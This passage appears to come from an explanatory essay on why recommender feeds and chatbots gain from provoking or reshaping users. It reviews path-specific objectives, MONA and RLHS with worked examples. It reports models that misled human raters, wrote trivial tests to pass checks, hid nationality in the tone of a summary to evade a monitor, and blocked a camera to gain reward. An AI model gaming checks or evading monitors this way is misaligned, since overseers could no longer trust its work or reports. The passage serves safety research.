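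A separate rater who reads an argument the next morning is also less likely than the user to be carried away by it. But the rater has to guess what the user felt, and may fall for the same flattery. Williams and colleagues cite research by Wen and colleagues in which language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead outside raters about factual and coding questions.

Another option is to ask for a judgement after the consequences are known. *RLHS* (2025) simulates what would happen if a person followed a chatbot's advice and shows the evaluator this outcome before asking for a rating. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this training served users' interests significantly better than training on immediate feedback, and satisfaction remained high. Someone who saw how an online quarrel ended might similarly give a lower rating to the post that started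 it.

Delaying the judgement does not help if the system has already changed the person's views, as with Bob, who by the end approves of the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues find that a system rewarded by a person's final judgement is even less constrained in influencing them than one rewarded moment by moment, because the person's earlier objections no longer count.

Ranking by stated preferences reduced anger in the simulated version of Twitter's feed. However, *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) reports that the industry has widely dropped recommenders that include people's ratings, because they predict behaviour less accurately. This lower accuracy is a weakness only if the aim is to predict behaviour. If people reply to posts they wish they had not seen, a good measure of their wishes should predict their replies badly.

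### Waiting for reactions or looking for them

A system that looks for informative reactions has an extra incentive to provoke people. Sadigh and colleagues expect that their method would also work for a robot sharing a task with a person. The robot might commit to one goal to trigger a reaction, "either positive or negative", that shows which goal the person wants. For example, it might pass someone the wrong tool.

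A system that waits for reactions instead of provoking them can misjudge people. In simulations, the car that did not probe sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones, and the reverse, which can be dangerous on a road. A feed that misjudges someone's taste in recipes does little harm, so there is less reason for it to probe.

Training on logged data removes the reward for probing, because a model cannot change an existing log. If the service chose some of the logged posts at random, the log also records how people react to posts that the usual ranking would rarely select. Some of those posts will anger people, but the service did not choose them for that reason.

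The loop returns if the company deploys the model, logs the new reactions and trains on them. Krueger and colleagues describe offline training as a common but potentially brittle way to hide incentives, because developers may not realise that it is hiding them and may later change how they train.

Training on logged data also removes only the gain from extra data and information. A feed that ranks posts by predicted replies can still promote insults, even if its model was trained on a perfectly random log.

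### Leaving anger out of the score

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose removing the part of the reward that a system gains through a "delicate" variable. A variable is delicate if designers cannot easily say what value it should have and deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm. Their main example is a user's preferences, but a user's emotional state would also fit the definition.

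A causal diagram shows what the method removes. Each arrow means that one thing affects another:

```
post ──→ reader's anger ──→ reply
post ─────────────────────→ reply
```

The lower arrow stands for everything else that might lead to a reply, such as an interesting question. A system can have an incentive to control the reader's anger only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through the anger, to its reward. The path-specific objective cuts the arrow from the post to the anger when it calculates the score:

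score of a post = expected reward if the system shows the post, but the reader's anger is what it would have been after a default post

This calculation is counterfactual because it combines one post with the mood that another would have produced. Suppose a feed earns 1 for each reply and the default post is a recipe.

| Post | Readers it leaves angry | Calm readers who reply | Angry readers who reply |
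|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 10% | 4% | 6% |
| Insult | 80% | 3% | 12% |

The ordinary score of each post is its overall reply rate:

- recipe: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 6% = 4.2%
- insult: 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 12% = 10.2%

The path-specific score uses the recipe's mood, 90% calm and 10% angry, for both posts:

- recipe: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 6% = 4.2%
- insult: 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 12% = 3.9%

The recipe now scores higher than the insult. Myopic training would still have favored the insult, because the replies come immediately. The path-specific score removes this immediate gain as well as any gain from preparing the reader for later.

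The causal arrow from anger to replies remains, so the system still responds to anger it did not cause. Suppose a football result has left 70% of readers angry, whichever post they see. The recipe then scores 5.4% and the insult 9.3%, so the feed would show insults to people who were already angry.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt intend this kind of flexibility, as their example shows. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its rewards as if the person were still on the path, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. This may be acceptable for a path, but a user might reasonably object to a feed that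 benefits from their bad mood, even if the feed didn't cause it.

The choice of default also needs care. If the company used its existing feed, which already left 80% of readers angry, the insult would keep its full score of 10.2% while the recipe would score 5.6%, so the method would preserve the anger the company had already caused.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* describes three ways to estimate the default state. Designers can simulate how it would develop under a policy they trust, write a rule for how it normally changes, or hold it at its starting value. In the simulated news service, all three reduced drift in users' interests by similar amounts, though the first did slightly better. They added less than 15% to training time. The researchers considered it fair to win loyalty by serving people well, so they left loyalty to the service unprotected, and it drifted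 as much as before.

The method would be harder to use outside a simulation. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally cannot identify these path-specific effects, because nobody can observe the same reader under both histories. Designers would have to add causal assumptions or rely on a simulator.

### Approving each step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address plans that take several steps. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses actions to maximise:

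reward now + expected future rewards

MONA replaces the future rewards with an overseer's judgement:

reward now + overseer's approval of the action

The overseer, who may be a person or a model, judges whether the action looks useful for what comes later. The approval must not depend on what actually happens later. The system can therefore learn plans that the overseer would expect to work, but training does not reward it for preparing a trick whose benefit comes only in a later step.

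Suppose a chatbot can open a conversation in three ways, with the following illustrative rewards.

| Opening | Reward now | Reward next turn | Overseer's approval | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a friendly remark | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Start a quarrel, then apologise | −1 | 6 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| Ask about the user's problem | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Ordinary training favours the quarrel because the apology relieves the user so much. Purely myopic training favours the friendly remark. MONA favours the question, which pleases the user less at first but looks useful to the overseer. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the quarrel as a trick, as long as the overseer sees no reason to approve of it.

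None of the experiments with MONA involved emotions. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A separate model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could easily pass. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on hidden, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and the difference appeared across ten training runs of each.

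In the second experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality.

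The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a block go in. Agents with a longer horizon learned to block the camera's view and push in two blocks, while the MONA agent pushed in one, as intended. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with very inaccurate approval, some horizons still let it do so without blocking the camera.

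A further experiment, with agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive. Ordinary training did not produce stable collusion, so MONA had nothing to prevent.

The results depend on keeping approval independent of outcomes. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model soon learned to influence this copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. A feed would have the same problem if its overseer approved posts according to whether readers came back the next day. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which studies this problem in the block-pushing task, warns that MONA's protection may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes, until the method amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. The same problem is a reason for caution about the delayed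 judgements in *RLHS*, which Farquhar and colleagues criticise on this point.

MONA's main drawback is that its agents miss good plans that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never have learned it. An overseer who could predict future rewards perfectly would remove this drawback, but would also already know the best plan. In early 2025, the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first.

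A larger limitation for provocation is that MONA does not address tricks that work in one step. Farquhar and colleagues say it cannot solve sycophancy, where a single flattering reply earns a high rating. It also would not stop a feed from showing an insult that gets an immediate reply, unless the overseer's disapproval outweighed the reply. MONA is better suited to companions and tutors that deal with the same person over many turns.

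### Anger that the system cannot see

Designers have to measure anger before they can leave it out of the score. Attempts to read it from faces are often wrong, and most services have no camera on the user.

A detector that never raises a false alarm may still offer little protection if it misses some anger. Suppose it detects half of the angry readers in the earlier example, and those it misses reply as often as the others. It then records anger in 40% of the people who see the insult and classes the other 60% as calm. Two-thirds of the group classed as calm are actually angry, and 9% of the group reply. The path-specific calculation treats these replies as unrelated to anger and gives the insult a score of about 9%, which is down from 10.2% but still far above the recipe's 4.2%. Detecting half of the anger therefore removes only about a sixth of the gain from causing it.

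Training a system on this score could make the problem worse, because the system would do best with posts that caused anger the detector misses, such as quiet resentment.

### Provocation without an incentive

Removing the incentive to anger people does not stop a system from angering them. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first kind of system, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

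The same distinction applies to emotions. Suppose the feed can also show a report about a flood caused by official negligence. The report angers 60% of readers and gets replies from 8% of calm readers and 9% of angry ones. Its path-specific score is 8.1%, the highest of the three posts, because people would reply to it even if it did not anger them. So the feed would show it and anger most of its readers as a side effect.

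*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* acknowledges this limitation. The method is safe only if the protected state is "stable", meaning that ordinary behaviour is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because people already withstand influence from many directions. Moods seem much less stable. Penalizing changes in mood would discourage a system from accidentally provoking anger, just as penalizing preference shifts discouraged changes in taste, but it would also discourage reports about floods, because those affect moods too.

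MONA has a similar gap because it removes only the training incentive for multi-step tricks. A model may still use tricks it learned from its original training data, as a companion that imitates fiction might.

### Which changes are acceptable

Some people want a system to change how they feel. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin argue that causal methods, including path-specific objectives, cannot distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Telling them apart requires knowing people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone might enjoy a film but wish they didn't. People also care how a change comes about, and may welcome a taste they set out to acquire but resent the same taste if a company gave it to them.

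Anger raises the same difficulty. The reader might be glad that the flood report made her angry but annoyed with herself for getting angry at the insult. A path-specific objective that protects her from anger treats both reactions the same way.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could show users what it has inferred about them and ask for consent before recommending something likely to change them. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about content so they can avoid films that provoke certain reactions. Such warnings may work better for emotions than for preferences, because people know from experience how a horror film makes them feel, but few can foresee how a year of recommendations will change their tastes. They concede that a recommender might respond by changing people's meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences) instead.

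Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count when a system can change the person it serves, and find a serious weakness in each.

| What the system should maximise | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's satisfaction at each moment, added up over time | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction as judged by the person at the end | Ignores the objections of the earlier person |
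| Satisfaction as judged by the person at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Satisfaction as judged by the person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve further |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without changing how the person would have developed | May leave the system with almost nothing it can do |
| Immediate satisfaction only | Still favours clickbait |
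| Satisfaction according to one chosen set of values | Someone has to choose the values |
| Results that every version of the person prefers to having no system | May permit only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues propose the last rule to allow influence that is clearly good. A comedy recommender might pass if people in every mood are glad to have it, while a feed of insults would fail if a furious reader wanted more and a calm one wanted none. But the rule might also forbid a therapist's question that a client values a month later, because the question makes the client miserable for an hour, and during that hour the client would rather not have heard it.

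The rules conflict even when the researchers assume that the system knows exactly how each version of the person would judge every action, so better measurement would not settle these cases. The researchers also note that a different story can reverse people's intuitions about an example without changing its mathematics. Bob's ratings of −100 and then +100 could equally describe someone who hates the first week of running and loves every run after that.
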